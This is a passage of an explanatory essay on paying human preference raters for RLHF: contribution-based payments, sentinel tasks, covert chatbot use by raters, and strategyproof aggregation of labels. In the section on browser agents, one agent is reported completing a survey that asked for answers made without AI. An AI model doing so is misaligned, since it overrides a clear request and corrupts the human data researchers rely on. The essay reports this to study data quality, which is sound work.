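*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that the copier's total under the Shapley value keeps rising with each copy, if copies add nothing to the model and extra data brings diminishing returns. In this example, the total approaches the full $100. Ben gains nothing by copying under the other two rules, although his second account still halves Ana's pay under the Banzhaf value. In a digit-recognition experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), the copier's combined Shapley value also rose with every copy, while the honest party's fell. A labelling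 company can limit copying by checking identities and assigning the pairs itself.

Careful work can also make a low contribution. When Ghorbani and Zou valued medical data from 22 British health centres, the Nottingham centre received a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. They attributed this to its unusual patients. Older people were more likely to have the disease in the population as a whole, but age made no significant difference in the Nottingham data. A careful rater whose tastes differ from those in the test set could likewise have a negative contribution.

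### Paying for influence

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, turn leave-one-out into a payment rule. The company measures the model's loss, which is the size of its errors on a test set, and pays for each data point in proportion to

influence = loss without the data point − loss with it

Richardson and colleagues avoid retraining the model for every data point by estimating how far it would shift if that point counted slightly less. The usual estimates average out to zero because a fitted model balances the pulls of all its data points. This makes the estimates awkward to use for setting pay. The researchers' correction removes this problem and makes the estimates more accurate, cutting the relative error from 16% to 0.3% on a crime dataset.

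They prove that a person maximises their expected payment by reporting honestly, provided that everyone else does and that people's observations are right on average. The company must still set the rate high enough to compensate people for their effort, which is difficult in a large project because two features of the formula weaken the incentive.

In Richardson and colleagues' calculation, later data earns less. The payment for a data point that arrives after x others is proportional to 1/(Q + x)³, where Q is the amount of data the company started with. If Q is 500, a point that arrives after 500 others earns an eighth as much as the first, and one that arrives after 1,500 earns a sixty-fourth. They want this effect because it encourages people to report early. But a preference rater needs as long to read the thousandth pair as the first, so the same work would earn less later on.

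The extra pay for honest work also shrinks as more of the data is honest. If a share p of the data is honest and people made up the rest without looking, their formulas imply that an honest point earns more than a made-up one by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The advantage is therefore a tenth as large when 99% of the data is honest as when 90% is. This calculation ignores the value of extra data in averaging out random error, so in practice some advantage would remain. By contrast, bonuses for agreement beyond chance reward effort least when other raters are careless.

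Richardson and colleagues checked their approximations on generated data and on public datasets about wine, air quality, crime and Parkinson's disease. They didn't pay anyone, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to the payments.

### Finding harmful preference labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, after reversing some labels to favour longer or more flattering answers. They then used influence functions to estimate whether each label raised or lowered the model's loss on a separate validation set. Given one altered and one unaltered label, the method rated the altered one as more harmful about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery.

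They also tried the method on the original labels. People reviewed the 100 labels that it rated most harmful and judged 47 to be wrong, 38 correct and 15 a tie. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 to be wrong. The method is therefore useful for choosing labels to check again, but fining raters on that basis would be harsh, because more than half of the flagged labels were not judged wrong.

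Processing 100,000 labels took about 11 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, so computing time is not the main obstacle at this size.

The results depended heavily on the validation set. For the length test, Min and colleagues built a set in which the preferred answers were both helpful and short. When they used pairs from HelpSteer2 instead, the 80% figure fell to 62%. A label gets a good influence score if it pushes the reward model in the same direction as the validation labels. The method therefore works like an expert check on similar pairs rather than the same ones, and it is just as unfair to raters with different tastes.

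Min and colleagues also simulated a non-expert, Bob, as a formula with adjustable weights. Bob used influence scores to learn how an expert, Alice, weighs qualities such as correctness and length, and Bob's labels moved closer to Alice's. The researchers recommend trying the method with people.

### Paying for the accuracy of the whole model

Two papers from 2023 consider a buyer who hires one supplier to both gather data and train a model. The buyer cannot observe how much data the supplier collected, so the buyer tests the model on examples the supplier has not seen and pays based on its accuracy.

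*Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) studies a buyer who pays a data supplier in proportion to the model's accuracy. It assumes that extra data always improves accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. With the right rate, the buyer gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what it would gain if it could see the supplier's effort. As with a linear bonus based on a single repeated pair, the guarantee holds even if the buyer tests the model on a single example, provided the supplier cares only about average pay.

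Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Delegated Classification*, study a buyer with a fixed budget and find that a threshold is often best. When the supplier chooses between a small and a large dataset, the smallest bonus that secures the large one is

bonus = extra cost of the large dataset / D

where D measures how well the test separates the two choices. It is 1 if the test always reveals which dataset the supplier used and 0 if it never helps. If the extra data costs $1,000 and D is 0.5, the bonus must be $2,000. A larger test set raises D and so lowers the bonus.

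Saig and colleagues also simulated a buyer who has to forecast the achievable accuracy from a small trial. The buyer lost a little accuracy when the forecast was slightly too low, but if it was even slightly too high, the supplier's best choice was to give up on the bonus and collect as little data as possible.

Liu and colleagues note that both models treat effort as the quantity of data and assume every label is correct. The contracts could suit a vendor that supplies an entire preference dataset, if accuracy also reflected how carefully raters labeled the data. The vendor would still need another way to pay its raters.

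### Betting on improvements

In *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) divide the payment among many people by having them bet on their changes to a model. The company publishes its current model, and anyone can propose a change by depositing enough money to cover what they could lose. The next person builds on the changed model. At the end, the company reveals the test data, and each person gains or loses money according to how much their change reduced or increased the model's loss on that data.

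Suppose each 0.01 reduction in loss is worth $10. Ana cuts the loss from 0.60 to 0.55, Ben raises it to 0.57, and Carl cuts it to 0.50. Ana gains $50, Ben loses $20, and Carl gains $70. The company pays $100 in total, which is what the overall reduction of 0.10 is worth. The total always matches the value of the overall change, because each person starts where the last one stopped.

Abernethy and Frongillo designed the scheme for people who can improve a model directly. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) mentions a later extension in which participants supply data instead, which is closer to a rater's job. But when two raters have identical data, the first to submit it gets all the credit. A rater who depends on the work for income may also be unable to risk a deposit. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest giving vouchers to early participants, which adds to the company's costs.

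They prefer this arrangement to a contest. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to improve its predictions of film ratings by 10%. Second place earned nothing, and an improvement of 9.9% would have earned nothing either. Such rules discourage anyone who expects to finish behind the leaders. A leaderboard that pays only the top few raters has the same drawback.

### One rater among many

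Liu and colleagues object to judging raters by the finished language model's performance because it is an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one rater's effort. A worked example shows how serious the noise is.

Suppose the company tests a reward model on 2,000 pairs and it gets 70% right. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about 1 percentage point. One rater supplied 500 of the 100,000 training labels. If doubling the dataset would add 2 points of accuracy, those 500 careful labels add about 0.014 points. Replacing them with coin flips would lower accuracy by about 0.029 points, more than leaving them out would, because random labels also dilute everyone else's.

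Suppose also that the rater would need 40 cents a pair, or $200 for the batch, to make up for the effort of careful reading. By the formula from Saig and colleagues, an all-or-nothing bonus based on the model's accuracy would have to be about $18,000, when the normal pay for the batch is $1,000, at $2 a pair. The rater would receive the bonus about half the time, mostly by luck. A linear bonus would have to be about $6,900 per point of accuracy, and chance alone would typically move the payment by about $7,000 in either direction. The theorem that one test example is enough still holds, but few raters could accept pay that depends this much on chance.

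The company can reduce the noise by testing the models trained with and without the rater's labels on the same 2,000 pairs. Then only the pairs on which the two models disagree matter. If they disagree on 20 pairs, the standard error is about √20 / 2,000, or 0.22 points, which is still nearly eight times the effect of the rater's care. On a leaderboard based on this measure, a fully careful rater would outrank a coin-flipping rater only about 54% of the time. Chance differences between training runs would make the ranking even less reliable.

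Scoring raters in teams makes the effect easier to measure. A team of 50 such raters supplies a quarter of the labels, which adds about 0.8 points in this example. But if they share the bonus equally, each receives only a fiftieth of the bonus their own care earns, so everyone is tempted to read less carefully and rely on the others.

Payment would also be delayed, because the company first has to collect the labels, train a reward model, train the language model and evaluate it. The rater may have left by then. Liu and colleagues add that developers evaluate language models on dozens of measures, so the company would have to decide which ones count towards pay.

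Influence estimates avoid part of the noise because they reflect small shifts in the reward model's scores, whereas a count of correct answers changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong. Min and colleagues detected biased labels with as few as 50 validation pairs. The estimates are also available before the language model is trained. Their main weakness is that they depend on the validation labels being correct.

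### Whose labels are in the test set?

Most preference pairs have no answer key, so a test set is itself a collection of people's choices. If experts made those choices, raters paid for improving the model are in effect paid for sharing the experts' tastes. A test set labeled by ordinary raters makes their shortcuts part of how improvement is measured.

Richardson and colleagues worked out when honesty still pays if the company builds its test set from the same reports that it is paying for. In their linear model, the share of honest reports must be greater than

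1/2 + (h − s) / 2r

Here h is the error that remains when a model trained only on honest data predicts honest reports, s is the same error for shortcut data, and r is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

This is a problem for preference labels because shortcuts are easier to predict than opinions. A model can perfectly predict the choices of raters who always pick the longer answer, so s is zero. The formula can be applied to preference labels recorded as 0 or 1, assuming length is unrelated to quality. On pairs that split careful raters 90 to 10, careful rating pays better than choosing by length only if more than 61% of raters are careful. On pairs that split them 77 to 23, more than 77% must be careful. Below these thresholds, the scheme would pay raters more for labels that make the reward model worse.

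Paying raters for agreeing with the current reward model has the same flaw in a simpler form. Suppose the reward model agrees with careful raters on 70% of pairs but picks the longer answer on 80%. At $1 per match, a careful rater averages 70 cents per pair, while someone who always picks the longer answer averages 80 cents without reading either one. The careful rater earns nothing on the other 30% of pairs, where an honest label would correct the model. Training on the resulting labels would strengthen the model's preference for length.

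### Paying when the model fails

A company can also look for quick signs that a piece of data will be useful, such as the current model getting it wrong, since a model learns little from what it can already do. Collecting examples that a model gets wrong is called adversarial data collection.

circe's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes how this affected a friend, R, who did maths work for Outlier. R wrote a question with a single final answer. A model given that answer tried to reconstruct the reasoning, and R marked and corrected the first wrong line. The model then tried again from that point, and usually needed up to three or four corrections. If the model got the question right quickly, the platform judged the question too easy and paid nothing, so R could spend an hour on questions and earn nothing.

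The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of R's assigned tasks were reviews of other people's questions at $25 an hour. If R spent equal time on both kinds of task, the average would be $37.50 an hour, and unpaid questions would lower it further. This is a second-hand account from one worker, and it can't show whether the rule produced better data than flat pay would have.

Unlike a contribution score, this rule quickly gives each worker a result for each item. But workers also bear the risk that the model will improve and reduce their pay. Suppose a question takes half an hour to write and earns $25 if the model fails. A worker earns $40 an hour if the model fails on 80% of the questions, but only $10 an hour if a better model fails on 20%. The workers who played games with an improving model earned more as it improved, because their bonus depended on the model's success.

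The rule is also likely to affect which questions workers submit. A worker would earn the same whether the model failed because the question was hard, because its wording was ambiguous, or because the stated answer was wrong. Outlier required other mathematicians to approve every question and answer, which should catch some of the flawed ones. A worker who finds one type of question that defeats the model also has a reason to submit many variations of it. Even good questions collected this way overrepresent the model's weaknesses, so the company can't use them to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

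If a company applied the rule directly to preference labels, it would pay raters for contradicting the reward model. At $1 per contradiction, a careful rater in the example above would average 30 cents a pair, while someone who always picked the shorter answer would average 80 cents. The company would need a second person to confirm that each contradiction was a real correction, which brings back the problem of scoring one person's preference against another's.

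A milder approach is to pay for features that usually make data useful. *INCLUDE-2.0*, which collects exam questions, adds 5% to the payment for contributions covering one or two subjects and 10% for those covering more. For 800 question-answer pairs at the base rate of 60 cents, a third subject raises the payment from $504 to $528. Contributors can work out the bonus before they start, and it doesn't depend on a trained model. But the formula counts subjects, not the number of pairs in each, so contributors earn the same extra $24 for a handful of questions on a third subject as for a few hundred.

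## What happens to incentives when an AI can do the rating?

An AI model can choose between two answers in seconds, which gives raters a new way to save effort. Some companies show raters an AI suggestion to confirm or correct, and some raters secretly ask a chatbot, usually against the rules. Either way, a rater can submit a plausible label without reading anything, and the usual quality payments may reward it.

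### Free-riding on a suggestion

Companies have good reasons to show raters AI suggestions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that preference labels made by people and AI together matched a trusted set of human labels more often than labels from people alone did, particularly on objective questions. But a reliable suggestion leaves the rater with little to correct. Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that motivating people to check AI output therefore becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises.

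Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the theory in a principal-agent model. The AI is wrong with probability p. The rater chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, the counterpart of η in the earlier models, and in the simplest version corrects each wrong suggestion with probability e. If the rater notices nothing wrong, they submit the AI's answer. The share of correct labels is then

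1 − p(1 − e)

Suppose effort e costs the rater e²/2 dollars per item, so catching half the errors costs 12.5 cents and catching all of them costs 50 cents. If the company pays R dollars per correct label, extra effort raises expected pay in proportion to Rp, so the rater's best choice is e = Rp. To keep e at 0.5, the company must pay 0.5/p dollars per correct label.

| AI error rate (p) | Pay per correct label | Correct labels | Expected pay for 100 items | Errors corrected per 100 items |
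|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 | 90% | $225 | 10 |
| 5% | $10 | 97.5% | $975 | 2.5 |
| 1% | $50 | 99.5% | $4,975 | 0.5 |

No company would pay $50 for a correct label. If a company kept paying $2.50 while the AI's error rate fell from 20% to 1%, the rater's effort would fall from 0.5 to 0.025. The labels would still improve from 90% to 99% correct because the AI had improved, but the company would be paying for human checking and getting almost none. This matters most if the few remaining errors are serious.

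In practice, a rater's effort would depend on how often they believe the AI is wrong. A rater who still thought it was wrong 20% of the time would keep checking at the old rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), also a theoretical paper, studies how such misperceptions affect effort. The model described above also leaves out people who check carefully because they want to do the job well, though AI suggestions may weaken that motive too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites research in which working with AI often improved people's performance but could reduce their intrinsic motivation.

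### How general is the problem?

Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear payment for accuracy, the expected cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. This result requires that pay never fall below zero. A $50 fine for each wrong label would create the same incentive as a $50 payment for each correct one, and at a 1% error rate and half effort, the expected fine would be 25 cents a label. But few raters could pay a $50 fine out of what they earn on a single comparison.

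They also give a weaker bound for every rule that depends only on accuracy and pays more when more labels are correct, including rules with thresholds and spot checks. For a rater who cares only about average pay, the cost grows at least in proportion to log(1/p), so it has no upper limit. At that minimum rate, cutting the error rate p from 20% to 1% would roughly triple the cost instead of multiplying it by about 20.

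The proof of this second result requires one payment rule to keep raters careful at every possible error rate. A company that knows p can adapt the rule and pay much less. Suppose p is 1% and the company pays $82 for a batch of 100 labels if all of them are correct, and nothing otherwise. In the same model, the rater's best choice is still e = 0.5, but the average cost is about 50 cents a label. The contract is harsh, because a rater who makes the intended effort earns nothing 39% of the time. The company also has to know the right answer to all 100 items, and the batches have to get longer as the AI improves.

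Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company might reasonably delay using better AI, accept its occasional failures without human checks, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Another possibility, according to Wharton, is an AI with predictable weak spots. Suppose an AI has a 1% error rate, and all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of items, where it is wrong 20% of the time. The company could send raters only those items and pay $2.50 per correct label. It would correct the same half an error per 100 items for $11.25 instead of $4,975.

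### Paying raters to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose adding sentinel tasks, where the company knows the AI suggestion is wrong, to catch raters who accept every suggestion. Ordinary gold questions rarely catch these raters because the AI suggestion is usually right.

The company pays a bonus for each sentinel task that the rater gets right. With the same effort cost as before, the rater's best choice is

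e = sentinel rate × bonus

If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is $10, e is 0.5, so the rater catches half the sentinels. The company then pays an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 = $0.25 per item in bonuses, regardless of the AI's ordinary error rate. Base pay and the cost of preparing the sentinels are extra.

A 25% sentinel rate with a $2 bonus would produce the same effort for the same average bonus, $25 per 100 items. The standard deviation over those 100 items is about $16 with rare sentinels and $7 with frequent ones. Frequent sentinels make pay more predictable, but the company then spends a quarter of its raters' time on items whose answers it already knows.

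### Experiments with simulated raters

Yin and colleagues tested their method on real datasets but did not test the payments on real people. One test used a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 US election. An AI model predicted whether each respondent approved of the candidates' post-election messages, and the researchers simulated raters who could correct the predictions. They aimed to estimate the approval rate as precisely as possible on a fixed budget. A second test estimated a relationship between two properties of proteins.

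The method determined which items to send to raters, how many sentinels to include and how large to make the bonus. It needed about 80% less money on the survey and 70% less on the protein data to reach the same precision as three other methods. It also gave more precise estimates in a third test, on incomes in California.

Further simulations of the survey relaxed some assumptions. In one, raters thought an ordinary item was only 80% as likely to be a sentinel as it really was. In another, they responded to the bonus with between 25% and 75% of the expected effort. The method still beat the alternatives.

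The simulated raters all behaved exactly as the payment rule's equations assume, so the savings depend on real people doing roughly the same. The comparison also required the other methods to pay for an effort level of 0.8, while the sentinel method was free to use whichever level gave the best value, which may account for some of the saving. None of the tests used preference labels or involved training a reward model.

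### Sentinels on preference pairs

When there are only two possible answers, a rater can collect every sentinel bonus by rejecting every suggestion. If 5% of items are sentinels and the bonus is $10, this earns an average of 50 cents an item without reading anything. A rater who makes the intended effort earns 25 cents, or 12.5 cents after subtracting the cost of that effort. Yin and colleagues' model excludes the strategy of rejecting everything because it assumes that raters accept each suggestion unless they find an error.

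The company could add an equal number of hidden items on which the suggestion is right, and pay $10 for those too. Raters would then earn 50 cents an item whether they accepted every suggestion or rejected every one. Raters who made the intended effort would earn 75 cents, or 62.5 cents after subtracting the cost of that effort. Including a few more correct suggestions than wrong ones would also give raters a reason to accept a suggestion when they found nothing wrong. This change would triple spending on bonuses, and nobody appears to have tried it on preference raters.

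Every sentinel also needs a known better answer, which most preference pairs lack. Sentinels therefore work better for pairs where one answer contains a planted factual error than for pairs that differ in style.

This restriction leaves out many of the pairs on which human judgment matters most. Suppose an AI disagrees with careful raters on 25% of contested pairs. The linear formula implies that $2 per correct label would keep e at 0.5, so the theoretical problem is mild for these pairs, but the company has no agreed answers to pay for. It does have agreed answers for clear pairs, where the AI is rarely wrong and accuracy pay is expensive.

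Raters must not be able to recognise sentinels before checking them. In the model, effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely the rater thinks it is to be a sentinel. If raters put that chance at 4% instead of 5%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can identify every sentinel at a glance, they make no effort on anything else. A sentinel that suggests choosing an obviously rude answer would be this easy to identify.

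Yin and colleagues consider real past AI mistakes the safest source of sentinels, because they look like any other mistake. But good AI models make few mistakes. At a 1% error rate and half effort, raters correct one mistake in every 200 ordinary items, while a 5% sentinel rate requires ten per 200. The company would have to reuse each past mistake about ten times, which gives raters a chance to share them, or create additional sentinels by altering correct suggestions. With preference pairs, it would also have to decide whether a past correction fixed an error or expressed a different taste.

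Planted errors also mislead raters about the AI. If the AI has a 1% error rate and 5% of items are sentinels, raters see a wrong suggestion on about 6% of items, and the company planted 84% of those. The theory assumes that raters know the sentinel rate and the bonus, so the company can announce the practice without revealing which items are sentinels. Yin and colleagues recommend transparent policies and fair wages for workers monitored this way.

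A company can avoid much of the problem by hiding the AI's suggestion at first. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected preferences between two possible actions by an AI agent, mainly to find out whether people thought it was leaking private information. Raters had to commit to a judgment before seeing an AI analysis, and could then revise it. This keeps them from copying the AI in their first judgment and gives the company a record of what they thought without it. However, the suggestion saves less time this way. A rater might also click at random and then adopt the AI's view, so any payment for careful work should depend on the initial choice.

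### The temptation to use a chatbot

Hiding the company's suggestion doesn't stop raters from getting one elsewhere. Suppose a rater is paid $2 per comparison and takes one minute to paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and click on the answer it picks. The rater would earn $120 an hour, compared with $40 for skimming and $12 for reading carefully.

A quality bonus may increase the temptation to copy a chatbot's answers. A rater who takes care over half the items has a 19% chance of getting at least nine out of ten gold questions right. If a chatbot gets each question right 95% of the time, a rater who copies it has a 91% chance of doing so. Copying may also produce consistent labels that often agree with colleagues' labels, especially if they use the same chatbot. Sentinel bonuses have the same weakness, because the rater's chatbot may detect errors that the company planted in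 another model's suggestions.

Some workers say they use AI out of fear. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells New Scientist's interviews with people who train AI. One of them, under the name Carol, began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. She then found it easier to run everything through a chatbot. Strict penalties for mistakes could therefore push some raters towards using AI.

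### How common is it?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of language model use among crowd workers in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They asked MTurk workers to summarise abstracts, then used keystroke records and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46% had used a model. The study had only 44 workers, according to *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets*, and summarising suits chatbots. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), which found that about a third of Prolific participants in summer 2024 reported using a language model for open-ended survey questions.

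In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin report newer figures from July and August 2025. They paid 250 people in the US $15 an hour to complete a survey about drones and privacy, with both multiple-choice and written questions. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words of outside text, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted using AI.

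| Platform and version of the survey | People | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk, 5 minutes, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5%, estimated by other methods |

The difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences within Prolific are not statistically significant. Prolific's 8% represents four people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. Disabling copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of the answers there were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

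These rates come from surveys with written answers, so they can't be applied directly to preference labelling. The experiment also kept the hourly rate constant, and nobody appears to have tested whether higher pay or a different bonus changes how many raters use AI.

The evidence closest to preference work comes from journalism. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors working on OpenAI projects, some of which ask people to rate ChatGPT's answers. Two said contractors had lost their work for using AI, and one of the three said reviewers had caught "tons" in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of them, told Cox its contracts forbid using AI and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used it on a task. The interviews show that some contractors use AI for this work but can't establish how many.

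### What detection can establish

Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used AI. Their method could flag someone who wrote answers in another program and miss someone who retyped a chatbot's text. When two researchers judged the answers by eye, they disagreed with the automatic flags on 17 people.

A preference rater is harder to catch because the final label is a click. The rater can copy a pair into a chatbot and choose the answer it prefers without pasting anything back, so neither of the pasting rules would apply. Taking a screenshot instead would also avoid leaving a record of copying. The company could count how often raters leave the page, but this signal was unreliable in the survey, and careful raters also leave to check facts. Requiring a written reason, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3, gives reviewers some text to examine, although a chatbot can write that too.

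Speed is also a poor indicator of AI use. The suspected AI users in the survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 67.4% of them answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots answered that question correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. They could not tell whether anyone used AI for the multiple-choice questions, which are the part of the survey most like preference labeling.

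Browser agents, which fill in web pages by themselves, leave different traces. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tried three of them on the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time, and Anthropic's Claude always refused when the survey included a request for answers made without AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version in 7 of 30 attempts. In nearly every completed survey, the agent identified itself as an AI, but the researchers never told an agent to lie. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that 98% of Prolific participants passed a video attention check that only 17% of AI agents passed. Such a check can detect an agent working alone, but a person with a chatbot in another window will pass it.

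According to Cox, the OpenAI contractors' internal rules warn reviewers that AI-detection tools are unreliable. Reviewers have to judge the overall pattern of someone's work, looking for signs such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion. The rules also say, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI", because the explanation would help people hide their use of AI. This secrecy also makes it hard for a rater to answer a false accusation, which could get their account closed.

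False accusations could be common even with a fairly good test. Suppose 8% of 1,000 raters use AI, and a test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest raters. It flags 64 AI users and 46 honest people, so about four in ten accusations are wrong. A flag is a reason to collect more evidence, but asking raters to defend their past choices may not provide it, because honest people often don't recognise their own choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's preferences between texts and found that 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

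### Losing the human preference

Raters who copy a chatbot's choices can do more damage than raters who choose at random. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer the shorter of two answers about the history of the bed, but a popular chatbot always chooses the longer one. If 30% of raters flip coins and the rest are careful, the shorter answer still wins 57% of the labels. If 30% copy the chatbot instead, the shorter answer wins only 42%, and the majority label reverses the careful raters' preference. The two answers tie when one rater in six copies.

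Survey evidence suggests that AI answers differ systematically from people's. Xu and Malkin found that 29.6% of the presumed human answers asked drone operators to delete personal data, compared with 11.1% of the suspected AI answers. The suspected AI answers were also more similar to one another. Zhang, Xu and Alvero likewise found that AI made answers more uniform and more positive, which hid differences between groups.

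Some reporting connects covert AI use with model collapse, in which models trained on AI-written text get steadily worse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, quoted by HuffPost Greece, thinks this is probably not happening in practice and says even 10% human data can prevent it. Preference labels pose a different risk because raters choose between existing texts. If they consult a chatbot, their labels could teach a new model that chatbot's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies a related bias in which AI judges favour models trained on text from the same or a related AI.

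Labels that raters copy from an AI may still be useful if the company wanted facts and someone checks them. They aren't evidence of a community's views, however consistent they look. In either case, the company has paid human wages for labels it could have bought more cheaply from an AI, and it doesn't know which labels were copied.

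## What if raters want to steer the model?

The effort model assumes that raters want to save effort and do not care what the company does with their labels, but some raters may care a great deal. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of raters who misreport their preferences to make a language model favour narratives that suit their views.

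A small bonus for care doesn't stop raters from trying to steer the model, because they can read every answer closely, get the gold questions right and still collect the whole bonus. Paying for agreement would make misreporting more expensive, but it would also penalise honest raters in the minority. Most proposals instead change how the company combines the labels, so that misreporting no longer works. Economists call a method strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports.

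### Averages and medians

Suppose five raters score the longer history of the bed from 0 to 10, and their honest scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Each wants the final score to be as close as possible to their honest score. The table shows what the rater whose honest score is 6 can achieve.

| Report from the rater whose honest score is 6 | Average of the five scores | Median (middle score) |
|---|---|---|
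| 6 (honest) | 5.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 0 | 3.8 | 4 |

Exaggerating brings the average much closer to 6 but doesn't change the median, because this rater's score is already above the middle one. A score below the middle would pull the median away from 6. The raters at 6 and 8 could not gain by exaggerating together either. However, if the rater at 8 opened two extra accounts and gave a 10 from each, the median would rise to 6, so the company still has to check raters' identities.

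When everyone is honest, the median is usually less precise than the average. If the five raters make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.89 points for the average and 1.07 for the median. The company would need about seven raters for the median to be as precise as an average of five.

The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose three raters give the longer answer a 4 and two give it a 10, while all five give the shorter answer a 5. The longer answer has the higher average, 6.4 against 5, but the shorter one has the higher median, 5 against 4. If the scores measure how much each rater benefits, choosing by median selects the answer with the smaller total benefit. Hiring more raters would not help if they split the same way.

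### Exaggerating with a choice of two

A rater can exaggerate a mild preference by acting on it every time, because a preference label doesn't record how strong the preference is. Suppose four raters choose the shorter answer on 40% of a certain kind of pair, and a fifth chooses it on 60%. If they label equal numbers of pairs, the shorter answer wins 44% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. If the fifth rater always chooses the shorter answer, it wins 52% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score shorter answers higher.

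*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in a model of RLHF that pools everyone's labels, raters always gain by overstating their preferences, and they gain more the more they overstate them. A self-consistency check would favour raters who exaggerate, because they always give the same answer when a comparison is repeated.

Raters can also manipulate comparisons among three or more answers. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard RLHF in effect uses a voting rule called the Borda count when it ignores differences between raters. Under this rule, an answer earns a point each time a rater prefers it to another answer. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, B wins by 7 points to 6, although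 most raters prefer A to B.

The survey suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the answer that beats every other answer head to head. Answer A would still win under that rule, by three raters to two.

### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues study a company that wants to maximise the average benefit to its raters, who represent the public. They describe each answer by a list of known features and each rater's tastes by a weight on each feature.

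In an example adapted from their proof, Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about detail. The company can train a model to write in a balanced style, worth 50 points to each of them, or a terse style, worth 75 to Ana and nothing to Ben. If both label honestly, the company chooses the balanced style, which totals 100 points to the terse style's 75. But Ana can label as if she disliked detail as much as she likes brevity. The balanced style then appears to be worth nothing to her, its total falls to 50, and the company chooses the terse style. Ana gains 25 points and Ben loses 50.

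The researchers show that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the benefit. They also prove that with k raters, a fully strategyproof method, under which no rater gains by lying, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable benefit. With five raters, that is a fifth, however many labels the company collects.

The proof relies on a theorem from voting theory, which implies that such a method must either always follow the same rater, ignoring all the others, or always choose between the same two options, however good the other options are. This is a worst-case limit, so a company would not necessarily lose four-fifths of the benefit on ordinary data.

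To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the company can adjust each feature without affecting the others. That is doubtful for brevity and detail, since a very short answer cannot be very detailed. Their method fits a separate set of weights to each rater's labels and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the labels leave the weights somewhat uncertain, the company then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the labels.

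If a third rater, Carl, shared Ben's tastes, the median weights would be 0 for brevity and 1 for detail. Ana could not change them by pretending to dislike detail, but her real liking for brevity would also have no effect.

The method is only approximately strategyproof. The most that a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels from each rater, so four times as many labels halve it. Each rater's pairs must also cover the full range of ways the model might behave. If raters are honest, the model falls short of the best possible one by at most the sum of two terms, which are proportional to

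√(d/k) and k√(d/n).

Going from 10 raters to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each rater supplies 16 times as many labels. The first term shrinks only if the median and average weights grow closer as the company adds raters, which would not happen if 60% of raters had one taste and 40% a very different one. These results are all mathematical and assume that a strategic rater labels every pair according to one consistent set of false tastes.

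### Giving accurate raters more weight

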